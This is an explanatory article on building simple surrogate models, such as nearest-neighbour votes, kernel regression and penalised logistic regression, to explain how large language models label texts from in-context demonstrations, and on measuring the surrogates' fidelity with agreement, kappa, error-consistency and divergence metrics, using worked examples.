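# Interpretable surrogate models for explaining in-context classification by large language models

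## What is in-context classification, and what is a surrogate for it?

In-context classification is a way of sorting texts with a large language model, a neural network that has learned from vast amounts of writing to predict how a text continues. The user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt, adds a new text without a label, and takes the model's continuation as the label. This doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. Researchers have tried the method on news, hate speech, film reviews and many other kinds of text.

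These models are so large that it is hard to say why they gave a text a particular label. A long-standing remedy is to use a surrogate, a simpler model that people can inspect, to explain the complicated one. Building a surrogate for in-context classification takes unusually little effort, because the examples in the prompt amount to a small training set and a person can fit a simple classifier to them directly. We still need to check whether that classifier gives the same labels as the language model. Even if it does, whether it explains those labels is a harder question.

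### One prompt, two sources for the label

A prompt for sorting film reviews might look like this:

```
Classify each review as positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a terrific cast.   Label: positive
Review: Dull from start to finish.                 Label: negative
Review: Terrific cast, sharp script.               Label: positive
Review: I want my two hours back.                  Label: negative
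Review: A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script.  Label:
```

Each of the four labelled reviews is a demonstration. The unlabelled review at the end is the query, and the language model whose label needs explaining is the target model. A prompt with only the instruction and the query is zero-shot. This vocabulary comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3 and typically used "few-shot" to mean 10 to 100 demonstrations.

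A capable model will probably answer "negative" here even zero-shot, since its training text must have included many complaints about good actors in bad films. Parametric memory is what the model learned in training and stores in its weights. When the prompt includes demonstrations, the model can draw on them, on parametric memory or on both, and the label alone doesn't show how much it used each. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, deliberately uses terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, quotes this caveat and notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" for cases where the model appears to be learning something new.

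Demonstrations can change the label a model gives. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) gave small language models eight demonstrations of an easy task, telling descriptions of dogs from descriptions of cats, and labelled all eight "cat". Six models of 0.8 to 8 billion parameters then labelled at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly. The drop is smaller than it sounds for three of the six, which scored only 51% to 56% with a balanced mix of labels, about what guessing would give. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B, which fell from 86% with balanced labels to 0%. It scored at least 90% with no demonstrations, so the knowledge was in the weights and the prompt overrode it. These were base models, not trained to follow instructions. In one instruction-tuned model, prompted through its usual chat format, the gap shrank to 18 percentage points.

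On familiar tasks, the weights seem to account for most of the labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's zero-shot labels with the labels it gave after eight correct demonstrations. On SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, 89.8% of the labels were the same, and accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 92.5%. On QQP, where the task is to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, only 34.9% were the same, and accuracy rose from 40.6% to 78.4%. An unchanged label does not prove that the demonstrations had no effect, since on an easy review the weights and the demonstrations both point to the same answer.

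One way to separate the influence of the prompt from that of training is to flip the labels in the demonstrations, so that good reviews are labeled "negative" and bad ones "positive". When Krishna Kumar did this on SST-2, 52.6% of the model's labels followed the flipped rule, about what chance would give with two labels. In contrast, *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that on tasks that require understanding a given context, every model in the study learned the flipped labels, including two with just over a billion parameters. How far a small model's labels follow the prompt when it conflicts with training probably depends on the task.

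### Simple models that stand in for complicated ones

Surrogates are much older than language models. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built on rule-extraction work that went back to 1988 and turned neural networks into decision trees, in which a short sequence of tests leads to a class. Their program, TREPAN, builds the tree by querying the trained network. It first relabels the network's training cases with the network's own classifications. At each branch it then generates more cases that would reach that point in the tree, uses the network to classify them, and picks the test that best separates the resulting classes. It considers at least 1,000 cases to choose each test and, in their experiments, stopped at 15 tests.

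On a set of heart-disease records, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly and the tree extracted from it 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1%. Craven and Shavlik also grew an ordinary tree from the labels in the records, without using the network, and it classified only 71.0% correctly. They did not report how often this tree agreed with the network, but the figure cannot exceed 86.5%, because two classifiers whose accuracy differs by 13.5 percentage points must disagree on at least 13.5% of the cases.

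Two decades later Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on describing the whole classifier and set out to explain one prediction at a time. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), makes many copies of a text with words deleted at random, collects the classifier's probability for each copy, and fits a linear model to those probabilities. Copies close to the original count for more. If f is the classifier, g the linear model, z an altered copy and π(z) its closeness to the original, LIME looks for the g that makes

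Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as possible while using no more than K words. Applied to the query above, the procedure would delete "terrific" from some copies and "dull" from others and record how the target model's probability of "negative" moved. The result holds only in the neighbourhood of that one review, and a word that matters there may not matter elsewhere. LIME has since reached language models: Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, describe its use on BERT, an earlier language model, after further training to detect fake news. They warn that the word weights often fail to add up to the model's actual output for the text.

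Such models are useful because a person can audit them by tracing a label back to specific examples or weights. A k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) vote gives the query the most common label among the k examples most similar to it. Suppose that similarity is the number of shared words, ignoring minor words such as "a" and "on", and that k is 3. The closest demonstration to the query is then "Terrific cast, sharp script", followed by "A warm, funny film with a terrific cast" and "Dull from start to finish". The vote is two to one for "positive", which is wrong. Anyone can trace the error to the two examples that praise a cast, which outvoted the one that complains of dullness.

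Logistic regression instead gives each word a weight, adds the weights up and turns the total into a probability. Fitted to these four demonstrations, it would count "dull" towards "negative" and "terrific" towards "positive". It would also count "script" towards "positive", only because the word occurs once, in a favourable review. A reader can see this by looking at the weights.

A simple type of model can still be hard to interpret. As Ribeiro and colleagues point out, no user can be expected to follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of features contribute to the answer, even if the user can look up the weights. A kNN vote is short enough to read, but the similarity scores often come from another neural network. In that case, the auditor can see which examples decided the label but not why the network placed them close to the query.

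### Given labels or the model's own answers

TREPAN's trees and LIME's linear models are output-fitted surrogates, which means they learn from the labels or probabilities that the target model returns. A demonstration-fitted surrogate learns only from the demonstrations and the labels the user gave them. The kNN vote on the film reviews is an example, and building it didn't require running a language model.

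In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) compared models of this sort with language models on six text datasets. For each test text, they retrieved the 1 to 30 most similar labelled examples and put them into the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat. They also gave the same examples to a kNN vote and a logistic regression. They call these simple models "classifiers" and use them to study how in-context classification behaves. The following sections treat them as surrogates, which is a more demanding use.

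A demonstration-fitted surrogate has a practical advantage because it can be built without querying the target model. An output-fitted surrogate needs the target model's answers, often thousands of them; Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 altered copies per explanation in their experiments with simulated users. Collecting these answers is easy when the classifier runs in seconds on a laptop, but harder with a large language model. Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) observe in *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* that even a single token (a word or part of one) often takes a non-trivial amount of computation, and that many models are reachable only through a company's text interface. Testing whether a demonstration-fitted surrogate matches the target model still requires collecting that model's labels on some queries.

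A surrogate that never sees the target model is also limited, because it is the same for every target model. On a dataset of offensive and inoffensive prompts, with ten demonstrations each time, Narnoli and Surdeanu found that GPT-4o-mini was right on 78% of the texts and Qwen-7B-Chat on 50%. The two models must therefore have given different labels to at least 28% of the texts, and on each of those, a surrogate built from the shared demonstrations had to disagree with at least one model. Parametric memory probably explains many of these differences. Craven and Shavlik's ordinary tree was at less of a disadvantage because their networks had learned from the same records as the tree, whereas a language model given four film reviews also uses everything else it has learned.

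Fitting a surrogate to the demonstrations, without using the target model's outputs, has one advantage. If the surrogate agrees with the model, the agreement cannot be an artefact of fitting one to the other.

### Matching the model, being right, and explaining

Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target model's outputs, whether or not either is correct. Accuracy is how often a model's labels match the true ones. Take a review whose true label is "negative":

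- The target model returns "positive" and the surrogate returns "positive": the surrogate is faithful and wrong.
- The target model returns "positive" and the surrogate returns "negative": the surrogate is right and unfaithful.

Craven and Shavlik measured the extracted tree's accuracy separately from its fidelity, which is how often it agreed with the network. On one of their datasets, of DNA sequences, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%). Equal accuracy is weak evidence of fidelity, because two classifiers that each get 60% of a two-label test right may agree on as little as 20% of it if their mistakes fall on different items. Narnoli and Surdeanu raise this objection to their own accuracy figures, then compare labels query by query using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

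Which of the two numbers matters depends on the surrogate's purpose. In his thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) distinguished between learning a model from data to perform a task and learning one to gain insight. A similar distinction applies to simple models compared with a language model. Narnoli and Surdeanu conclude that kNN can safely replace the language model where the demonstrations are relevant to the query. For that purpose, kNN needs to be about as accurate as the language model, and a user who wants correct labels has no reason to mind if it avoids some of the language model's mistakes.

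A classifier can be more accurate than another and still be a poor explanation of it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It scored 94.0% on held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host", and it scored only 57.3% on new web pages. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored lower on the original posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). The second version is clearly better for sorting web pages, but it would be a misleading explanation of the first classifier's labels because it leaves out many of the words that drove them.

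## How is a simple model fitted to the demonstrations in a prompt?

Fitting a surrogate to a prompt's demonstrations takes five steps, and the target model takes part only in the last:

1. Copy the demonstrations and their given labels out of the prompt.
2. Turn each demonstration and the query into a vector, a list of numbers.
3. Fit a simple model to the demonstrations' vectors and labels.
4. Use the simple model to label the query.
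5. Run the target model on the full prompt and compare its label with the surrogate's.

The steps have to be repeated over many queries because one comparison is weak evidence. If every query comes with the same demonstrations, one surrogate is enough for all of them. Narnoli and Surdeanu instead retrieved new demonstrations for each test text, so they fitted about a thousand separate logistic regressions for about a thousand texts from AG News, a collection of news stories. Each regression had its own weights, which could explain at most the target model's label for one text, so no single set of weights describes the target model.

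### Turning texts into vectors

The simplest vector has one entry per word and records how often the word occurs. A common refinement, TF-IDF, gives less weight to words that occur in many of the texts. People can read these vectors, but the vectors miss synonyms, so "funny" is as far from "hilarious" as from "dull". A sentence embedding is a vector from a neural network trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. It handles synonyms better, but its individual entries don't correspond to named features. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

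Narnoli and Surdeanu used embeddings from the Sentence-BERT network to determine which texts counted as neighbours, but fitted the logistic regression to TF-IDF vectors of the retrieved texts. Their two surrogates therefore differ in features as well as in method, and if one agrees better with a language model, either difference could be the reason. Another weakness of word vectors is that a query word has no effect if the vocabulary comes only from the demonstrations and none of them contains that word. In the film-review query ("A terrific cast, wasted on a dull script"), "wasted" is such a word, although it is probably the most informative one for a human reader.

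The choice of vector can affect accuracy considerably. Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, fitted logistic regressions to 17 sentence-classification tasks with 100 labelled examples each. Average accuracy was 80% with vectors from the last layer of the language model Llama 2 7B, whose input also included an instruction describing the task, and 73% and 75% with two dedicated sentence-embedding models. However, a surrogate built on a language model's internal vectors is less independent of the target, especially if that model is itself the target.

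### Votes and kernel regression

Let s₁, …, sₙ be the similarities of the n demonstrations to the query, and y₁, …, yₙ their labels. Each demonstration gets a weight w, and the share of a label c is

share(c) = (sum of wᵢ over demonstrations labelled c) / (sum of all wᵢ).

The surrogate returns the label with the largest share. The methods differ only in the weights:

- **Unweighted kNN vote:** wᵢ = 1 for the k nearest demonstrations and 0 for the rest.
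- **Similarity-weighted vote:** wᵢ = sᵢ for the k nearest and 0 for the rest.
- **Kernel regression:** wᵢ = K(x, xᵢ), where x is the query, xᵢ is the demonstration and K is a function that grows with their similarity. A common choice is exp(sᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ sets how quickly the weight falls as similarity drops.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, use the formula ŷ = Σ yᵢK(x, xᵢ) / Σ K(x, xᵢ). This is an average of the demonstrations' labels yᵢ, each weighted by the similarity K(x, xᵢ) between its input xᵢ and the new input x. With "positive" coded as 1 and "negative" as 0, ŷ is the share of the total weight on demonstrations labelled "positive". They propose the formula as a theory of what the language model itself computes, but it can serve as a surrogate whether or not that theory is right.

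Suppose a prompt has five demonstrations, and all five take part in the vote.

| Label | Similarity | Unweighted | Weighted by similarity | Kernel, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 8,103.1 |
| negative | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 403.4 |
| negative | 0.55 | 1 | 0.55 | 244.7 |
| negative | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 148.4 |
| positive | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 7.4 |
| **Total for positive** | | 2 | 1.10 | 8,110.5 |
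| **Total for negative** | | 3 | 1.65 | 796.5 |
| **Surrogate's label** | | negative | negative | positive |

The kernel gives "positive" a share of about 0.91, so the same prompt yields opposite labels depending on how steeply the weights fall. With this kernel, the label is "positive" for any τ below about 0.36 and "negative" above it. When τ is very small, the nearest demonstration alone determines the label, and when τ is very large, the result matches the unweighted vote. Changing k has a similar effect, since the unweighted vote gives "positive" at k = 1, a tie at k = 2 and "negative" from k = 3 on.

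Each version shows which demonstrations decided the label and what would have changed it. Under the unweighted vote, relabelling any one of the three negative demonstrations would flip the label. Under the kernel, relabelling one of them would not change the label, but removing the closest demonstration would flip it. Both versions are easy to follow, but their predictions conflict, so at most one can be right about the target model.

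Weighting by raw similarity changes little because similarities within a prompt tend to be of the same order. In the example, the nearest demonstration has less than twice the weight of the fourth. With ten demonstrations, the accuracy of Narnoli and Surdeanu's weighted and unweighted votes differed by at most three percentage points on all six datasets, so they used only the unweighted vote to measure agreement with the language models. A steeper kernel might still give different labels.

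Writing the similarity scores into the language models' prompts gave both kinds of model the same information. Most of the language models' accuracies then changed by three percentage points or less, although Qwen-7B-Chat's rose from 50% to 71% on the dataset of offensive and inoffensive prompts.

### Penalised logistic regression and short trees

A logistic regression doesn't consult the demonstrations when it labels a query. It condenses them beforehand into one weight per entry of the vector. If x is the vector, a the list of weights and b a constant, the probability of "positive" is

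p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + a·x))).

The sum b + a·x is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities. Fitting means finding the a and b that make

−Σ [yᵢ ln p(xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − p(xᵢ))] + λ‖a‖²

as small as possible. The first part is large when the probabilities are far from the given labels. The second part is the penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. (Buckmann and Hill print the formula without the leading minus sign, which a minimisation needs.) Without a penalty the fit has no solution when a linear model can separate the two classes perfectly, since larger weights always bring the probabilities a little closer to 0 and 1.

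A person can read a model's weights directly when its inputs are word vectors, but the entries of an embedding have no names, so relating their weights to words takes another step. Buckmann and Hill deleted each word in turn and recorded how much the classifier's score changed. On financial news sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and one annotator's judgements was 0.31 for single words and 0.66 when they deleted whole grammatical units. Part of the gap probably arises because deleting one word often leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Buckmann and Hill caution that phrase-level deletions are hard for people to label.

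A logistic regression has no classes to separate when all the demonstrations share one label. For prompts with a single demonstration, Narnoli and Surdeanu had their regression return that demonstration's label. The same rule is the natural choice when ten demonstrations all have the same label.

A short decision tree is even easier to read. For the four film reviews, a single test is enough. If the review contains "cast", the label is "positive"; otherwise it is "negative". This tree fits every demonstration but gets the query wrong. A test for "terrific" would do the same, so the demonstrations give no reason to prefer either tree. If the tree works on embeddings, a test has the form "entry 212 is above 0.03", which explains little even when the tree is short.

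### When a nearest-neighbour vote only counts labels

When the demonstrations are the k labelled texts most similar to the query, an unweighted kNN vote over the same k texts returns the most common label in the prompt. Similarity determines which texts are retrieved but doesn't affect the vote. Narnoli and Surdeanu's comparison uses this kind of vote, so their agreement figures for kNN measure how often a language model returned the majority label in its prompt.

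This makes agreement hard to interpret, because retrieved texts tend to have the same label as the query. With ten demonstrations, all ten labels were identical for 49% of the test texts in AG News and 26% of those in SST-2, the film-review sentences, but for only about 5% in two of the other datasets. Suppose a prompt contains ten business stories as demonstrations and a news story about an airline as the query, and the target model returns "business". The vote matches that label whether the model compared the story with the demonstrations, followed the most common label, or recognised a business story from parametric memory.

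There is some evidence that language models do favor the most common label among the demonstrations. *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024) cites earlier findings of this bias and argues that it arises because each extra demonstration with a given label adds to the total attention on that label. The effect may be small in ordinary prompts. *Beyond Performance* (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models with eight demonstrations and found that, for most tasks, an uneven mix of labels made little difference unless it was extreme. However, the mix is often extreme when demonstrations are chosen by retrieval.

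A researcher can distinguish these explanations by changing the prompts. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) describes one method, retrieving similar texts only from classes other than the query's true one. A target model that still returns the true label is probably relying on its trained weights. Distinguishing label-counting from comparison requires prompts like the five-demonstration example, where the nearest demonstration's label differs from the majority label. Balancing the labels also removes the majority, but an unweighted vote over all the demonstrations then always ties, so the surrogate has to use a smaller k or unequal weights.

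### Ten examples and hundreds of features

A logistic regression fitted to ten demonstrations, each represented by a vector with hundreds of entries, has far more weights than examples. Ten such vectors are almost always linearly independent, so some linear model will reproduce any labels for them, including random ones. A perfect fit to the demonstrations is therefore no evidence that the weights are meaningful.

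Buckmann and Hill calculate how likely a single vector entry is to separate the two classes by chance. With n examples in each class, an entry unrelated to the labels has probability 2(n!)²/(2n)! of being higher for every example of one class than for every example of the other. For n = 5, that is 1 in 126. The Llama 2 vectors have 4,096 entries, so on average more than 30 would separate ten examples perfectly by chance. The expected number falls below one only with eight or more examples per class.

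Because so many models fit the demonstrations, the penalty determines which one is reported. In the film-review prompt, "sharp" and "script" occur only once, in the same positive review. The fit depends only on the sum of their two weights, so the data don't determine how to divide it. The squared penalty above, known as ridge, splits the sum equally. The lasso penalty, which adds up absolute values instead of squares, doesn't depend on the split, so the software may put the whole weight on either word. The query contains "script" but not "sharp", so the split could change its predicted label.

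Models with similar accuracy can have a few weights or several thousand, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which to choose. Buckmann and Hill found that λ barely affected the accuracy of their ridge models, whether they trained on 10 examples or 100. Lasso generally did worse than ridge on small samples, but on larger ones it often came close while using fewer than five of the 4,096 entries.

Refitting the surrogate on different examples helps show which of its weights are stable. When Buckmann and Hill trained models on different random sets of 30 examples, the scores of the important words varied little. This is encouraging, but they had first compressed the vectors to ten entries, and a typical prompt has fewer than 30 demonstrations.

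### Surrogates that ignore order

Shuffling the demonstrations can change the label given by a language model, which processes its prompt in sequence, but not the surrogate's label, because the formulas above do not depend on order. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain this sensitivity, since a kernel regression should be "order-ignorant". Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Order Matters* that reordering demonstrations shifted accuracy almost as much as replacing them.

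The order of demonstrations may matter less in longer prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that accuracy on classification tasks varied less with order as the number of demonstrations grew. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that shuffling twelve demonstrations left the model's average margin unchanged, even though the model attended more to the later ones. However, averages can hide changes in the model's output on individual queries, which a surrogate must match to be faithful.

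Order sensitivity limits fidelity. If the target model labels a query "positive" under seven orderings out of ten and "negative" under the other three, a surrogate that ignores demonstration order can match at most seven of those labels. Running the target model under several orderings shows how often its labels agree, and the surrogate's fidelity should be judged against that rate. If demonstrations are always listed from most to least similar to the query, a bias toward early or late positions will look like a bias toward similar or dissimilar texts, so it helps to vary the order.

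### Choosing settings without inflating the result

A researcher must choose the vectors, k, the weighting, τ and the penalty. Picking the combination that agrees best with the target model inflates the measured agreement if the same queries are used for choosing and for reporting the score. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026), which used kNN on images, tried two similarity measures, two weightings and five values of k, or 20 combinations. Suppose 20 surrogates each had a true agreement of 75% with a language model, and a researcher tested all of them on the same 100 queries. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 83% on average by luck. Real settings give overlapping errors, so the inflation would be smaller but still present.

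A surrogate's settings should be chosen on one set of queries and its results reported on another. Li and colleagues chose the order of demonstrations this way. They picked the best of 128 orderings on 1,000 development examples and measured its accuracy on 500 separate test examples. About 250 development examples were enough. *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) likewise used a validation set to choose the temperature of a kernel-weighted vote for classifying texts.

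The surrogate's settings can be chosen to best match either the target model's labels or the given labels on the development queries. Matching the target model's labels makes the surrogate slightly output-fitted, so some of the agreement may come from the tuning. Using the given labels avoids this and needs no calls to the target model. Labelled text is often plentiful, as in AG News, where Narnoli and Surdeanu had 120,000 training texts to retrieve from. However, the settings that predict the given labels most accurately may not be the most faithful to the target model.

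When the demonstrations are the only labelled texts, a researcher can hold out each in turn and predict its label from the others. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026) used this leave-one-out method on a large image dataset, but the method can fail badly in a small prompt. If a positive review is held out from the four film reviews, one positive and two negatives remain, so an unweighted vote predicts "negative". Holding out a negative review likewise gives "positive", so the vote scores zero out of four.

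Borrowing settings from earlier work avoids tuning, but they may not suit a different kind of data. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) used a temperature of τ = 0.07 for an image classifier because its network had been trained with that value. According to *Unsupervised Feature Learning in Remote Sensing* (2019), an image very close to the query counts about six times as much at this temperature as one 30 degrees away. There is no reason to expect the same value to suit sentence embeddings, whose similarities may be more tightly bunched.

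Because each choice can affect the explanation, readers need to know what the researcher chose and how much the result depends on it. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting the type of surrogate, its penalty and its kernel settings, along with how much the explanation changes across random seeds and small changes to the input. For the five-demonstration prompt, the researcher would report that the label is "positive" only when τ is below about 0.36.

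## How is a surrogate's fidelity measured?

A fidelity test records the target model's label, the surrogate's label and, if available, the true label for each query. Fidelity measures differ in what counts as agreement and how much agreement is expected by chance, so they can give very different results on the same labels. For example, on the 872 film-review sentences of SST-2, with ten demonstrations per prompt, the kNN vote and GPT-4o-mini agree on about 72% of the labels. Their Cohen's kappa is 0.44, but their error consistency is only about 0.10.

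Narnoli and Surdeanu published the kappa and the two accuracies (0.92 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.72 for the vote). The other two figures are calculated from their tables.

### Raw agreement and the contingency table

Raw agreement is the share of queries on which the two labels match:

A = (queries with matching labels) / (all queries).

It needs no true labels. For 26.49% of the SST-2 sentences, all ten demonstrations had the same label, and on these the vote matched GPT-4o-mini 87.45% of the time. The other 73.51% had demonstrations with both labels, and the match rate fell to 65.83%. The overall agreement (arithmetic) is therefore

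A = 0.2649 × 0.8745 + 0.7351 × 0.6583 ≈ 0.716.

Target models sometimes return an output that isn't a permitted label. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) warns that discarding such outputs inflates consistency scores. It instead treats each invalid output as its own label, which can't match anything, and the same rule works for surrogates.

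Raw agreement is misleading when one label dominates. If a target model labels 90% of queries "offensive", a surrogate that always answers "offensive" agrees with it 90% of the time. A contingency table makes this visible. It has a row for each label the target model gave and a column for each label the surrogate gave, and each cell counts the queries that received that pair of labels. The queries for a surrogate that always gives the same answer all fall in one column. More generally, matches lie on the diagonal, and the other cells show which labels the surrogate confuses.

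### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that the label frequencies alone would produce. Let t(c) be the share of queries to which the target model gives label c, and s(c) the surrogate's share. Then

E = Σ t(c) · s(c), and κ = (A − E) / (1 − E).

The constant surrogate above has E = 0.9 and A = 0.9, so its kappa is 0. For SST-2, A = 0.716 and the published kappa of 0.44 imply that E is about 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected with two equally common labels.

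Under common guidelines listed in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), kappa values between 0.4 and 0.6 count as "moderate" agreement. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), Klein, Meven and colleagues prove that if one classifier copies a share of another's answers and draws the rest at random from the same label frequencies, kappa equals the share copied. The vote therefore agrees with GPT-4o-mini about as much as a surrogate that copied 44% of its labels and drew the rest at random.

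Kappa fully counts agreement that arises because both classifiers are right. Two students who both know a subject will give many of the same exam answers even if they have never met, so their kappa will be well above 0. Such agreement is enough for a user who wants to replace the target model with the surrogate, but it is weak evidence that the surrogate captures anything particular to that model.

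### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people fail on the same pictures. Their measure, error consistency, applies the kappa formula to records of right and wrong answers instead of labels. If the two accuracies are p and q, and errors fall independently, the expected agreement is

E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

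With only two labels, two classifiers give the same label exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so A stays at 0.716. The rest is arithmetic:

E = 0.92 × 0.72 + 0.08 × 0.28 ≈ 0.685

error consistency = (0.716 − 0.685) / (1 − 0.685) ≈ 0.10.

The accuracies alone predict almost all of the agreement. Because they are rounded to two decimals, the true value could be from about 0.08 to 0.12, but the conclusion is the same across that range.

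The same figures are enough to rebuild the full table of right and wrong answers. All the inner cells are calculated from them, and the numbers in brackets are the values expected if errors were independent.

| | kNN vote right | kNN vote wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini right** | 67.8% (66.2%) | 24.2% (25.8%) | 92% |
| **GPT-4o-mini wrong** | 4.2% (5.8%) | 3.8% (2.2%) | 8% |
| **Total** | 72% | 28% | 100% |

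GPT-4o-mini mislabels about 70 sentences. The vote mislabels nearly half of those, compared with 28% of all sentences, so their mistakes are somewhat related. But by far the largest group of disagreements is the 24% of sentences that GPT-4o-mini labels correctly and the vote doesn't. A surrogate that mislabels these sentences can't explain how the model got them right.

A stricter measure excludes queries that both classifiers get right, so easy queries can't raise the score. It is the share of the remaining queries on which both give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a rate of this kind to compare language models. By calculation, the rate for SST-2 would be about 12%, compared with 7% if the classifiers erred independently.

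Error consistency also has a flaw, because it corrects for accuracy but not for label frequencies. Two classifiers can score high just because both usually give the common label. On Narnoli and Surdeanu's dataset of offensive and inoffensive prompts, GPT-4o-mini and the vote are each right 78% of the time and, by the same arithmetic as before, agree on about 93% of prompts. Their error consistency is therefore about 0.79, but the published kappa is only 0.33. Both seem to answer "offensive" nearly all the time, so they make the same mistakes on the inoffensive prompts.

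Kappa and error consistency can each mislead when reported alone. Kappa can be high because both classifiers perform the task well, and error consistency can be high because both tend to predict the same label. The contingency table shows which is happening, and it takes little space when there are only a few labels.

### The accuracy gap limits agreement

A difference in accuracy forces some disagreement, as it did for Craven and Shavlik's ordinary tree. In general, as Geirhos and colleagues show for records of right and wrong,

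|p + q − 1| ≤ A ≤ 1 − |p − q|.

For SST-2, the calculated limits on label agreement are 0.64 and 0.80, so the observed 0.716 is near the middle of the range the accuracies allow. Changing k or the similarity measure can raise agreement above 0.80 only if it also changes the vote's accuracy. The upper limit holds for any number of labels, but the lower limit can fall further with more than two because both classifiers may choose different wrong labels.

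The gap also limits error consistency. Its maximum, at A = 0.80, is 0.37, so a value of 0.10 is a little over a quarter of the maximum (arithmetic). Klein and colleagues advise against interpreting raw error consistency when accuracies differ, and derive a correction. In their model, one classifier copies a share of the other's right and wrong answers, and error consistency equals that share times a factor that depends on the accuracies. If the vote copies from GPT-4o-mini, the factor is about 0.47 and the share is about 21%, but if GPT-4o-mini copies from the vote, the same data give a share of only 8% (all arithmetic).

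The factor becomes 1 when the reference classifier is right exactly half the time, and Klein and colleagues recommend designing experiments to meet this condition. For surrogates, this would mean choosing harder queries or drawing equal numbers of the target model's right and wrong answers. The sample would then be smaller, with only about 140 sentences from SST-2, because GPT-4o-mini makes so few mistakes.

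Error consistency is also less useful for very accurate models. It is 0 whenever exactly one classifier is perfect, however many errors the other makes, and undefined when both are perfect. As language models approach perfect scores on standard datasets, there are fewer errors to compare.

### When the interface returns probabilities

Labels hide how sure a classifier is. A target model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.99 and a surrogate that gives it 0.51 agree on the label, while probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 count as a disagreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use nearly the same example to argue for a probabilistic version of error consistency, which they call CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). If P(c) and Q(c) are the two classifiers' probabilities for label c on one query, then

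A = average over queries of Σ P(c) · Q(c)

E = p̄q̄ + (1 − p̄)(1 − q̄) / (C − 1),

where C is the number of labels, and p̄ and q̄ are the average probabilities that each classifier gives to the true label. The final score is again (A − E) / (1 − E).

Error consistency counts two different wrong labels as agreement, and CAPA corrects this. If the target model labels a news story about a war "sports" and the surrogate labels it "business", error consistency counts that as agreement but CAPA doesn't. With two labels and no probabilities, CAPA reduces to error consistency, so for SST-2 it would also be about 0.10.

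A is the chance that the classifiers would agree if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities, so it doesn't measure how close the two sets of probabilities are. Suppose a target model gives two labels probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A surrogate with 0.49 and 0.51 scores A = 0.4998, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 scores slightly higher, at 0.5098, even though its probabilities are far from the target's. Goel and colleagues also give a probabilistic Cohen's kappa, which uses the same A and calculates E from each classifier's average probability for each label, so it doesn't measure closeness either.

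A divergence measures the distance between probabilities directly. The best known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(c) · ln(P(c) / Q(c)),

which is 0 when the two match. It becomes infinite if the surrogate gives probability 0 to a label that the target model considers possible. An unweighted vote does exactly that whenever all the demonstrations have the same label. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing P and Q with their average M:

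JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M).

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence ranges from 0 to 1. For the two surrogates just compared, it works out to about 0.0003 and 0.27, so it ranks them correctly. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (2023) argues for divergences on similar grounds, since classifiers that choose the same label can differ widely in confidence. But a divergence doesn't correct for chance. Accurate classifiers look similar just because they all put most of their probability on the true label. Goel and colleagues call correcting for this an open problem.

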